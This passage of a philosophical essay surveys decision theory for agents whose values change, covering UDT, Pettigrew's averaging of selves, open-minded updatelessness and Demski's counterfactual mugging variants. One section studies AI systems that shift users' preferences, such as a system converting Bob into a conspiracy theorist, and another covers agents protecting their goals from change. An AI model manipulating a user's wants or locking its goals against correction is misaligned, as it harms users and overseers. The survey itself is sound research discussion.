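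An altruist has less trouble, because he can give up the $1,000 to benefit whoever gets the $10,000. Christiano admitted that this reasoning can go very far. Whenever it matters what you would do if you saw something, you could suspect that you are only a hypothetical version of yourself seeing it, and then you could never fully learn from what you see. He accepted the reasoning only in part. His concern for others was roughly stable, partly because he wasn't certain that this is the real world, but his concern for himself was not. He was tentatively comfortable with UDT, although he no longer thought that the instability of other ways of deciding was much of an argument for leaving the small box.

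### Reasons for the days to cooperate

Even if Tuesday's creature doesn't care about Monday's goals, the two might do better by helping each other. They can't bargain in the ordinary way, because Monday's creature is gone by the time Tuesday's creature could return a favor. Christiano suggested two other reasons to cooperate.

Suppose each day's creature can spend an hour tidying the workshop, which saves the next day's creature three hours. If they all do it, each gains two hours overall. The creatures think alike apart from their goals, so Tuesday's creature might expect Monday's to have made the same decision it makes. If their decisions are correlated strongly enough, and it would take a lot of effort to stop its goals from changing, Tuesday's creature has a reason to tidy up. But tidying would help Wednesday's creature and do nothing for Monday's art.

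Tuesday's creature could have a reason to help Monday's if Monday's can predict what it will do. Suppose Monday's creature tidies the workshop only if it foresees that Tuesday's will spend an hour on art. Tuesday's creature then does better if it is the kind that returns the favour, since it gives up one hour and saves three. Christiano thought that it should at least return what Monday's creature had done for it. That obligation is limited and wouldn't justify spending all of Tuesday on art.

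One commenter pointed out that both reasons seem to disappear when Tuesday's creature walks into the workshop, because it can then see whether Monday's creature tidied up, and its own decision is no longer evidence of that. An agent that follows evidential decision theory, choosing whichever action would be the best news, would keep the three hours and do nothing in return. It would cooperate only if it didn't yet know what Monday's creature had done, or if it cared enough about worlds that don't seem to be real, perhaps because it might be in a simulation.

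Christiano agreed that this kind of cooperation would work only for UDT agents, or for agents unsure whether they exist only in someone's imagination. He said readers unsympathetic to UDT could ignore the passage. He had included it because a supporter of UDT might otherwise call the creature unreasonable for working against itself.

The owner of the grain store is in the same position as Tuesday's creature after it has seen the workshop. It already knows its ancestor built the store, so nothing it does with the grain now can give it new evidence about that. It might feel grateful or think it owes something in return, but these would be moral reasons of the kind Madison gave.

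### Whether to stop such changes or reverse them

In the comments, Wei Dai returned to his 2011 question. He asked whether Christiano, if he were about to be copied and could alter his brain so that both copies would keep caring about each other, would do so, and whether he should. Christiano answered that, if possible, he would want to resolve to keep caring about his copies even after learning which one he was. He did not particularly want to rewind his values to before earlier changes. He thought that ordinary moral or decision-theoretic arguments would already lead him to care a good deal about his copies.

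His reason for stopping this particular change was that it would randomly give him one of two sets of preferences. Suppose a coin decides which copy faces the copied egoist's choice between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 for the other. Before the toss, each copy can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units if both are selfish, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 if both care equally about the two of them. Both copies are therefore better off with a mixture of the two selfish preferences. In this case, the mixture is also what Paul wanted before the copying, so he can achieve it by keeping his preferences as they are.

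The midnight creature has no such argument for keeping Monday's goals, because a love of art isn't a mixture of what Tuesday's and Wednesday's creatures want. The ancestor in the grain store example may have such an argument. If it might have joined any of several peoples, and would have come to favour whichever it joined, its equal concern was a compromise between all its possible successors, which gave it a further reason to guard against that concern narrowing. But the present self knows which people it joined, and it would do worse by its own values if it returned to the compromise.

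Wei Dai asked which copies the compromise should include. Christiano had said that an agent free to modify itself would benefit from an efficient compromise among all the copies that later split off from it. But if the agent stops its preferences from changing, those copies will all want the same thing and have nothing to compromise about. The compromise could instead be among the copies that would have existed without the modification, but Wei Dai asked why the agent should care about them.

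Another commenter doubted that mutual gains explained much of the benefit. He thought that future selves similar enough to gain from cooperating could often do so without changing their values, if they followed evidential decision theory and expected to decide alike. In his view, fixing one's values mainly changes which future selves are likely to exist, and makes selves with good opportunities to help give to those who would benefit, in proportions the earlier self thinks fair. He still approved of this, but some future selves would predictably lose, so it is no longer a bargain that every self has reason to accept. It also relies on the earlier self's way of comparing one self's gains with another's.

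A different reader objected to locking in values at all. He argued that if our future selves are separate agents, making them share our values looks like brainwashing. We wouldn't call it altruism to deny people contraception to save them from sin, since they don't want to be saved that way. Respecting what other agents want also makes it easier to cooperate with them.

Christiano largely agreed. He thought that a creature with changing preferences should respect the values of its predecessors and successors as it respects those of other agents, and that their similarity to it somewhat strengthened the case. He was inclined to be generous about the kinds of value change that have occurred over past millennia, because "we could have been in their place", but was more cautious about sufficiently new kinds.

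His generosity doesn't support returning to an ancestor's preferences. If we should accept the kinds of change that separated medieval people from us, we have less reason to undo them. Respect for predecessors is a reason to give some weight to what they wanted. But that respect extends to successors and everyone else, so the owner of the grain store should consider many other people's wishes besides the ancestor's.

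### Can an earlier self's intention bind a later one?

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses Hedden's view to argue against updateless decision theory. Christiano treats an agent's earlier and later selves as separate because they care about different people. DiGiovanni thinks they would be separate decision-makers even if they shared all their values, because they have different evidence. On his view, the self who has seen into the boxes in transparent Newcomb has no reason to leave the small box behind, whatever the self who hadn't yet looked would have wanted.

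DiGiovanni says that the earlier self should decide for both selves if it really can make the later self leave the small box. But intending this doesn't make it happen, and it doesn't oblige the later self to go along, any more than one person's support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. If the earlier self is confident that the later self will leave the box because it expects the later self to recognise that doing so is rational, it has assumed the point in dispute.

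A critic might answer that following through on intentions is part of being rational, since there is always a gap between deciding and acting. DiGiovanni thinks this gap rarely matters, because usually the person learns nothing relevant in between or the original decision already settles what he does. In transparent Newcomb, however, he learns what is in the boxes and then still has to choose.

People do often get their later selves to do things they won't feel like doing. Someone who has worked himself up to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home. Someone who has promised a friend to keep a secret may later be able to tell it without being caught, but his conscience makes him not want to. In these cases, the earlier self has changed what the later one wants or how hard its options are. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine preparing himself so well that, with both boxes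 open in front of him, he would feel worse taking the extra money than leaving it.

The critic can also appeal to a value that both selves share, since both want the big prize, which is $1 million in DiGiovanni's version. DiGiovanni replies that the later self can already see whether the money is there, so leaving the small box can't make it more likely to be there. The critic may then say that the later self is really choosing a policy, and that leaving the small box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this is true only from the standpoint of someone who hasn't looked. Judging the later self from that standpoint assumes that updateless decision theory is correct.

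The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the opposing intuition. In the desert, Parfit's hitchhiker would gladly set up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he later refused to pay his rescuer, so why not skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni answers with another example. Suppose your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in the city with the driver. The driver, who is harmless, demands that she burn $5. Burning the money would do nothing to bring about your rescue. DiGiovanni thinks your later self is in the same position.

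The comparison leaves out any promise the hitchhiker made, as well as gratitude and honesty, which may be why most people would pay the driver. But a later self who pays because he cares about keeping his word is acting on his current values, and DiGiovanni does not object to that.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* is more optimistic about what an earlier self can do. It recommends making a single "great commitment" as soon as possible, which is to always do what it would have been good to have committed to. It compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it. In its hardest case, you must take one of two transparent boxes. One contains a live bomb that will burn you to death, and the other a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion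 cases, put the live bomb there only if it expected you to choose the glitter. Someone who has made the great commitment takes the live bomb and dies, out of loyalty to a past self who judged that avoiding the cleaning was worth such a small risk of death.

Whether anyone could keep such a commitment is an empirical question, as the essay accepts. Some of Christiano's readers had already argued about it. One said that committing yourself just means running a simple rule in your head, and that people can certainly follow the rule "take one box". Another replied that commitments turn out to be weaker than people thought when the time comes. If the commitment holds, DiGiovanni can agree that making it was wise, since the later self has nothing left to decide. If it doesn't, the later self has to choose, and the essay's appeal to loyalty will persuade only someone who already values being loyal.

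DiGiovanni draws the same distinction in a summary that he extended in July 2026, part of his series of short posts *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined Sally, who cares only about money and has no precise probability for rain. She can take two bets, one after the other, that together guarantee a profit, but her vague beliefs permit her to reject each of them. Elga objected that if she rejects the first bet and plans to accept the second, the plan can't affect what she ought to do about the second, because it doesn't change how much money she would win or lose by accepting or rejecting it. DiGiovanni replied that he was proposing a binding commitment, which would leave Sally with no further choice to make.

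He also grants that it might be useful to convince yourself that updateless decision theory is right, even if it isn't, but he worries about where this belief would lead. People have used the theory to defend conclusions about situations in which no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind a later one. They may also overestimate the power of their intentions and make sacrifices for a commitment that they never really made because they could always have decided otherwise. The owner of the grain store would make this mistake if it gave up its grain because its ancestor had resolved that every successor should, even though the ancestor had done nothing to make that resolution binding.

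## Weighing earlier and present preferences together: proposals from 2019 to 2026

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a manuscript published as a book in 2019, Pettigrew (2018) argues that the present self should try to be fair to all the stages of a life rather than follow only its own preferences. If those stages are like separate agents, the present self resembles the chair of a committee whose other members can't attend. His theory is the most developed case for something like the Compromise option in the grain store example, because it can give an ancestor's preferences some weight without letting them decide everything.

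### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew had spent more than ten years wondering whether to adopt a child. He expected parenthood to change his values, so he didn't know which values to use in deciding. He considered letting his future values settle it, but this gave too little weight to what he valued now. He also considered asking which values he would prefer to have. But as he points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021), a new parent may come to prefer having a parent's values, so this preference can change too.

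He therefore treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision on the group's behalf, and should choose the act a that maximises

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ × Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

Here s is a way the world might turn out, and P(s) is how likely the present self thinks s is if it takes action a. Uₛ,ᵢ is self i's utility function in s. The weights αₛ,ᵢ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

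In the grain store example, there are two selves and the result of each option is certain. If the ancestor gets weight w and the present self gets the rest, Restore scores 10w, Keep scores 10(1 − w), and Compromise scores 7w + 7(1 − w), which is always 7. Compromise wins when w is between 0.3 and 0.7, Keep wins below that range, and Restore wins above it. Setting w to 1 means deferring to the ancestor entirely. The result also depends on how good the middle option is. If both selves had scored Compromise at 4, it would not win at any weight, because either Restore or Keep always scores at least 5.

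The average of earlier and present preferences guides what an agent does without changing what it wants. The agent neither locks in its current values nor returns to its earlier ones, and it may choose Compromise while still wanting to choose Keep.

Pettigrew averages the utilities of a person's selves at different times but uses only the present self's beliefs. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, and the present self's best estimate already takes into account what the others thought, so none can complain if it uses that estimate. They could complain if it considered only its own desires.

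Averaging an ancestor's preferences with the present self's can import the ancestor's old beliefs, as the wagon of grain shows. Before the messenger came, the ancestor's figures were 2 for sending the wagon and 3.2 for holding it. The present self's figures are 0 and 0.4. Weighting the two selves equally gives 1 for sending and 1.8 for holding, so the wagon stays. If the ancestor's values are combined with the present self's beliefs instead, the ancestor's figures become 9 and 0.4. The averages are then 4.5 and 0.4, so the wagon goes. Pettigrew says that to avoid importing old beliefs, the agent must describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of its selves ever cares about. That may be hard if the ancestor cared about distinctions its successor no longer notices.

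Pettigrew defends averaging with a dominance argument and what he calls the Principle of Minimal Mutilation. To illustrate this kind of reasoning with the grain store, suppose the group scored Restore and Keep at 5 each and Compromise at 10. Both selves score Compromise at 7, so lowering the group's 10 to 7 would bring its scores closer to those of both selves and make them an equally weighted average of the two. More generally, if a group's scores are not a weighted average of its members' scores, some weighted average is closer to every member's scores than the group's current scores are. But this argument doesn't determine which weights the group should use.

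### How an ancestor could earn some weight

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do partly by what he wanted ten years ago. Parfit's example of a person who once wanted to be a poet but no longer does seems to support Brandt. Pettigrew replies that Brandt's view requires a person to give every past self zero weight in every decision, so a single good counterexample would refute it.

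Pettigrew considers Bill, a lifelong committed atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. People who think Bill shouldn't call one may suppose that his past values still count. Pettigrew thinks the case doesn't show this, because Bill still has those values and is merely tempted to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who is converted by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and then fatally injured on her way home. Her values have changed, and it seems fine for her to call a priest.

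Pettigrew's own counterexample begins with two cases. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and worked long hours to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but she knows that her grandmother, who has died, wanted her to go. Nobody would think it unreasonable for Roshni to let this tip the balance. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, missing time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics, which she can do only because of that earlier work. Pettigrew thinks she may, and even should, give some weight to what her past selves wanted.

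Under his Beneficiary Principle, a self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by its past selves must give their preferences some weight. Larger sacrifices create stronger obligations and require more weight. If the later self didn't seek the benefit or couldn't refuse it, the obligation is weaker but requires the same weight. So an agent that never asked for its upbringing may still be obliged to give its ancestor's preferences some weight.

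The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that nobody can throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He also imagines captives who take turns making all the decisions. Whoever is in charge should consider the others' wishes, even if they haven't made any sacrifices for him. But the waiting captives have to live with his decisions, whereas the ancestor in the grain store example has already had its turn and won't go hungry if the present self ignores it.

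The principle also needs to exclude people who do favours to create obligations, so Pettigrew counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any if her intentions were fulfilled. Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that Roshni could choose for herself. If she did it so that Roshni would go to university, it was an investment, and Roshni doesn't owe her grandmother's preferences any weight.

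Oddly, the principle gives an ancestor that worked to get its ranking followed less claim to be heard than one that didn't. An ancestor that built the granary so that its successors would feed everyone equally would have no claim, but one that built it for them to use as they saw fit would have one. Madison, by contrast, thought that the beneficiaries of an improvement had to carry out the wishes that came with it. Blandine's case also becomes less clear, because Pettigrew first says that her past selves made their sacrifices for the sake of music, but when he applies the principle he supposes that they wanted to leave her in a good position to choose. If they worked only so that she would become a musician, she doesn't owe their preferences any weight.

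The benefit must also be just. If earlier members of the lineage had filled the store by robbing the next valley, this principle would not require the present self to give their preferences any weight. Pettigrew proposes a similar principle for people who benefit from harm done to others, which would give weight to the wishes of the people who were robbed.

### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights, and the limits he does find are closer to moral ones. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he says the duty to one's other selves "leaves a lot of wiggle room". He doesn't require equal weights, because they could alienate a person from her own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves more strongly connected to the present self. The connection might be shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices one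 self made for the other. A distant ancestor with a very different psychology will usually share few memories, beliefs or values with the present agent, so most of its weight would have to come from its sacrifices.

The present self has to judge all this, and its own values may influence its judgement. A self that cares only about its own people may conclude that it has little connection with an ancestor who cared about everyone. Suppose the ancestor planned for the two selves to count equally, which favours Compromise, but the present self later gives the ancestor a weight of only 0.2. Keep then scores 8, Compromise 7 and Restore 2, so the ancestor's plan fails, much as the plans of Strotz's planner do. Pettigrew accepts that agents whose weights change over time can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but he denies that this makes them irrational.

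The result also depends on which ancestors the present self includes. Under a hypothetical rule, each stage of the lineage gets half the weight of the one after it. With two stages, the present self gets 2/3 of the weight and the ancestor 1/3, so Compromise wins. If the present self also counts an older stage that ranked the options as it does, the weights from newest to oldest become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The impartial ancestor's share falls from 1/3 to 2/7, so Keep, the present self's preferred option, wins. Dividing the same history into more stages could also change the result, unless the weights were adjusted to compensate.

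Even so, the theory gives an ancestor less power than some alternatives do. On one view of rational planning, a person should choose the plan she now likes best and then follow it exactly. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew objects that this would stop her from ever acting on new preferences, and sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should constrain her so much.

### Putting different minds on one scale

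Averaging the selves' utilities makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to averaging northern hemisphere temperatures in Celsius with southern hemisphere temperatures in Fahrenheit. As with the earlier sums for the grain store, we can't derive a common scale from the selves' choices alone.

The range of 0.3 to 0.7 depends on how the table scales each self's preferences. It scores each self's worst option 0 and best option 10. This amounts to what Pettigrew calls the zero-one rule, which treats everyone's worst outcome as equally bad for them and everyone's best as equally good. If the differences between the options mattered ten times as much to the ancestor as to the present self, Compromise would win only when w was between about 0.04 and 0.19, and Restore would win easily at equal weights. Choosing a weight therefore does little to determine which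 option wins until the scale is also chosen.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested that people could make such comparisons through empathy, for example by asking themselves whether they would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Pettigrew doubts that this works for the changes that most interest him, because a person without children may be unable to imagine what she would care about as a parent. A distant ancestor's mind might be even harder to imagine.

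Pettigrew thinks a method he calls the Matching Intervals Solution works for changing selves, although he thinks empathy and the other standard methods, which are closely related to it, do not. To use it in the grain store example, the agent would need two outcomes whose difference mattered equally to both selves, perhaps a winter with enough food and a winter without. A lineage whose psychology has changed enough might not have such a pair. If the ancestor barely noticed hunger and its successor dreads it, using the difference between those winters would distort every later comparison.

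Pettigrew defends the comparison partly by arguing that the strength of a desire is a real feature of a mind. A stronger desire makes a person more disappointed when she doesn't get what she wants, and more willing to take risks for it. Strohmaier and Messerli also treat preferences as real mental states, which many economists deny. But on their account each state compares two alternatives, so it could show that the ancestor preferred Restore to Keep without showing how strongly. An ancestor also can't contribute a score for options it never considered. Strohmaier and Messerli say their discussion doesn't conclusively settle how to choose when preferences change.

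### Can an ancestor that no longer exists gain anything?

Pettigrew holds that benefiting someone means bringing the world closer to what she permissibly values. He claims that we benefit the dead at least when we bring about something they consistently and permissibly valued throughout their lives. Roshni would therefore benefit her grandmother by going to university, and choosing Restore or Compromise could benefit the ancestor.

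In the reversed example, where the ancestor wanted to shut strangers out, its wish might not be "permissible" and so might not count at all. The present self needs a view about which values are permissible to decide this, and averaging preferences can't provide one.

Another difference is that Roshni's grandmother died still wanting Roshni to go to university, whereas Blandine changed her mind about music. Pettigrew answers that if a person is a group of selves, Blandine's past selves didn't change their minds either, but stopped existing with their values intact. Someone who thinks Blandine is a single person who has lived through the change could accept everything he says about the grandmother and still deny that Blandine should give any weight to her old ambition. Hedden's view that earlier selves are like other people for questions of rationality would help Pettigrew, but it wouldn't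 show that a past self benefits when its wishes are satisfied.

Pettigrew also assumes that values aren't beliefs about what is objectively good. If they were, he says, an agent would normally have taken its past views into account already, as it does with its past beliefs about the weather. The ancestor's opinion might then deserve no further weight, however much the ancestor had sacrificed. The assumption matters for an agent wondering whether it has got some moral fact wrong, because averaging the two rankings wouldn't show how reliable the ancestor was.

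### An assistant for someone who changes

An AI system that serves a person faces a similar choice, and can also influence what that person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled this by letting a person's way of scoring outcomes change over time. They compared eight objectives an AI system might have, four of which are closest to the choices facing a lineage.

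Under the initial objective, the person's first preferences score every step. Under the current objective, each step is scored by the preferences the person has at the time, and under the final objective every step is scored by the last ones:

Initial: Σₜ R₀(t)

Current: Σₜ Rₜ(t)

Final: Σₜ R_H(t)

R₀ is the person's first scoring function, Rₜ is the one they have at step t, and R_H is the last. The combined objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, covers every scoring function the person could come to have. The system may act only in ways that score at least as high as doing nothing under every one of these functions. Among those, it must choose one whose score can't be raised under one function without being lowered under another.

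In their main example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and gives being shown one a score of −100. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each further showing a score of 100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system with the current objective will show him conspiracy theories three times rather than do nothing, because that scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The table gives the result for each objective.

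| Preferences used | What the system does to Bob | The main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Current | Converts him if it has at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Converts him even if it has only one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Combined | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

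Pursuing the initial objective can also make someone miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants most to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then scores each step at −10. A successor that defers to an ancestor could likewise be miserable, living a life that only the ancestor wanted.

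Pettigrew's average doesn't automatically protect Bob either. Over three showings, the original Bob scores the whole course at −300 and the converted Bob scores it at 300. If the converted selves together have more than half the weight, the average favours converting him. Pettigrew could say they should have less weight, perhaps because they have little connection with the Bob who exists now. But the person setting the weights would have to decide that, because the average itself doesn't depend on how a self got its preferences.

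ParetoUD requires no weights, but its results depend heavily on what happens if nobody acts. If the grain would otherwise go to the present self's group, as in Keep, ParetoUD would forbid Compromise because it would lower the present self's score from 10 to 7. If the alternative were a fair coin toss between Restore and Keep, worth 5 to each self, only Compromise would be allowed. If the grain would otherwise rot and each self scored that at 0, all three options would pass, and the rule would give no basis for choosing between them. An agent that already controls the store can therefore use this rule to defend whatever it is doing now.

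Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a different story about Bob, in which the influence might seem desirable. The reversed grain store example works the same way. It may be impossible to tell from the scores which self should have authority. Carroll and colleagues think there may be no definitive answer to what is best when preferences change, but they are cautiously hopeful that machines could make acceptable trade-offs, since people often manage to help each other without a theory that settles this.

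### Judging a change by the preferences it leads to

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should place limits on how they do it. Their proposed system would try to improve a person's well-being while respecting several constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires that

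D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the course of events, θ_T is what the person prefers at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back from that point. The designers will allow dissatisfaction of at most ε. This constraint would permit the case of a student who resented a demanding teacher but is later glad of the lessons.

So would the converted Bob if he were glad of his conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from the course they would have taken under some baseline. The system must also not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences. They also want it to avoid setting the person's immediate wants against their deeper values, and to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. Unlike the final objective, their proposal doesn't let the last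 preferences decide everything.

If reflective endorsement were the only test applied to a lineage, the ancestor would have no say. If the present self looks back on a century among one people and is glad that its concern narrowed, the change passes, even if the ancestor would be horrified, because only the present self's judgment counts. If the present self came to regret the change, the change would fail, but the present self's own preferences would already be enough to reject it.

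The limit on influence helps the ancestor only a little. Suppose, on an invented scale, that its concern for outsiders started at 100 and would have fallen to 60 without the machine, but falls to 50 with it. The limit applies only to the 10-point difference, because the baseline already includes the other 40-point fall. A designer could choose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline isn't good enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. But choosing a better one requires a view about which changes are improvements, and the ancestor and its successor disagree about that.

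Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict of reflective endorsement depends on when someone makes the assessment, and mention judging over a longer period as an alternative. For a continuing lineage, any assessment date is somewhat arbitrary. The impartial ancestor was once the lineage's latest stage, and could have been glad of whatever had made it care about everyone. The present self can be glad to have lost that concern, and a successor may one day be glad that it returned.

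## How far back an updateless agent should go: proposals from 2023 to 2025

An agent that follows updateless decision theory carries out the policy that looked best from an earlier viewpoint, so the theory also has to specify how far back that viewpoint should be. A lineage has had many viewpoints, and the earliest were based on the least knowledge.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, by the AI researcher Abram Demski (2024), describes a case in which the agent's choice depends on how far back it goes. An agent starts out unsure whether it will live on Earth or in Lizard World, and gives each a probability of one half. The lizards admire agents that update on what they learn, so they reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to refuse Omega's request for $100 in the counterfactual mugging that Wei Dai discussed. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is $20,000. The agent turns out to live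 on Earth, where it meets Omega and sees the coin land tails.

| Viewpoint | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning which world it is in | $2,475 | $10,000 | Refuses |
| On Earth, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 | Pays |
| After seeing tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuses |

Two agents that both do what would have looked best beforehand can act differently, depending on how far back they go. An agent that goes back to just before the toss pays Omega, while one that goes back to the beginning refuses, for the sake of a reward in a world where it has never lived.

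Supporters of updatelessness haven't agreed on how far back to go. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes the strongest view, on which the agent goes back as early as possible, when it knew nothing about the universe except what pure reason could establish. This can be before the agent existed, because whoever was deciding whether to create it may have reasoned about how it would behave. The essay objects that a prior is just a mistaken belief unless it captures something about reality, and that going back so far magnifies any mistakes. UDT can also go back to earlier beliefs about mathematics, so an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a theorem.

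A later starting point, such as when the agent first knows the basic facts about its world, looks safer. According to the essay, the agent couldn't simply make all its commitments at that moment, because no real agent can think through every useful commitment at once. It has to work some of them out later and act as if it had already made them. The essay presents a more hopeful view of an agent that makes commitments as it goes along, using everything it currently knows. That agent would do well in games like Omega's only if it had anticipated them. If it could rewrite itself from birth, it might also make its first commitments while it still knew almost nothing.

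### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

Some possibilities may never have occurred to an earlier self, so its probabilities don't account for them. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do if it thinks of such a possibility after committing. They worry that artificial agents might commit without much thought in a rush to do so before their rivals, as a driver in a game of Chicken might throw out her steering wheel.

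A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan when it discovers a possibility it hadn't considered. An open-minded agent adopts a new prior that includes the possibility, using the probabilities it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. This isn't ordinary updating, because the new prior still isn't conditioned on the agent's observations.

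In the main example, Alice and a predictor drive towards each other. The predictor moves first, but it has already foreseen how she will respond. Alice loses 10 if neither swerves and they crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. She plans never to swerve, and expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve.

When the predictor keeps going, it occurs to Alice that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve, whatever they foresee. She asks what probability p she should have given to crazy predictors at the start. The policy of never swerving has an expected value of −10p, since a normal predictor would have swerved. The policy of swerving whenever the predictor keeps going is worth −1, since a normal predictor would foresee that and keep going. She should therefore swerve if p is above 0.1. If she thinks p should have been 0.5, never swerving is worth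 −5, so she swerves.

If Alice settles on a p of 0.05, never swerving is worth −0.5, so she drives on. A normal predictor would have swerved for her, so this one must be crazy, and she will crash. She has become open-minded about what she might meet, but she still decides as if she hadn't met it yet. An agent that updated on what it saw would have swerved whatever the value of p, losing 1 instead of 10.

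Open-mindedness also exposes Alice to manipulation. If she would put p above 0.1, a normal predictor can deliberately keep going to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then loses 1 to a predictor that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues consider letting agents ignore new possibilities whenever there is a risk of this kind of exploitation, but they prefer to accept the loss, because Alice would have planned to swerve if she had known about crazy predictors all along. A critic replied that the rush to commit would continue, because agents would race to do alarming things to make each other think of new possibilities.

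Alice constructs the new prior now, by her present standards, and no earlier Alice held it. An open-minded agent therefore defers less to its actual ancestors than an ordinary UDT agent does. Suppose the early self in the grain store example resolved to keep the store sealed all winter, without having imagined that damp grain could turn poisonous. An open-minded successor would ask which resolution would have been best, taking that danger into account, and might well open the doors. This would overrule the ancestor's resolution, but probably wouldn't go against anything the ancestor cared about.

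A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* worried that the proposal presupposes answers to problems that people are still very confused about, including how to set a prior in the first place. Macé and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem, and they leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. They suggest, though, that an open-minded agent might want to close its mind if it expected staying open to lead to preferences it doesn't now endorse. Omohundro's reason for protecting one's goals applies here too.

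### Paying every week on the same coin

Demski's best-known example in defence of open-mindedness involves no new possibilities. Omega asks for $100 after the coin lands tails, and the agent pays. Omega then returns every week for ever and asks again, using the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which a simulation of the agent paid after tails.

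From a prior of one half, each payment is worth the same $4,950 as the first. After 100 weeks the agent has given away $10,000, and from the prior the policy of making those payments was worth

0.5 × (−$10,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $495,000

so it goes on paying. It has known for almost two years that the coin landed tails. But its policy still gives heads a weight of one half, and nothing it learns later will change that unless it revises its prior.

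Demski expected many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week. For those who didn't, he replaced the coin with a binary digit of π, so the agent gives up money for the sake of a mathematically impossible world. One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* worked out the total over fifty years and still thought it a good bet. Another would keep paying on the coin but not on the digit, because a universe with a different digit might not fit with everything else we observe. Demski conceded that the example mostly appeals to people who already share his unease, and thought Lizard World was more persuasive.

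One critic of Lizard World pointed out that an agent that updates can also base its behavior on a strange hypothesis, for example by never eating apples in case a god rewards this after death. Demski thought the problem was much worse for UDT, because an updating agent can at least disregard Lizard World once it knows it is on Earth. Another critic suggested that for every world that rewards a policy there may be one that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that all the rewards and punishments would cancel out.

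One of his remedies is to let the starting point move. Let Pₙ be the agent's beliefs after n weeks of updating. Under a condition he calls Eventual Learning, the agent in week t follows UDT with the prior

P_f(t)

where f(t) keeps growing without limit, though it may lag far behind t. For an invented example, let f(t) be half of t. An agent that sees the coin land tails in week 10 decides in week 19 from what it knew in the middle of week 9, so it pays. In week 20 it decides from what it knew in week 10, so it stops. It has made ten payments, and would have received $100,000 if the coin had landed heads.

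If an agent meets the Eventual Learning condition, none of its ancestors keeps its authority forever, even over beliefs, though Demski didn't claim that rationality requires the condition. With the same lag, a thousand-year-old lineage would act on what it knew at five hundred, and in another thousand years it would act on what it knows today.

One objection is that an agent that expects to update will want to stop itself from doing so. Before week 20, the agent in the example would like to bind its later self to keep paying. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would not modify itself either. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, by Demski and colleagues, now proves that one version of UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself if its prior is coherent and it knows every logical truth. The result doesn't establish which prior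 to start from, because a prior that gives Lizard World a probability of one half can be coherent.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Another critic objected that in any single decision, an agent either uses what it has learned or does not. Demski answered that an agent facing a series of offers can accept some and refuse others. In his example, the agent starts with $500 and Omega comes five times. Demski treats the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails as two parties to a bargain, and chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of their final wealth.

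| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
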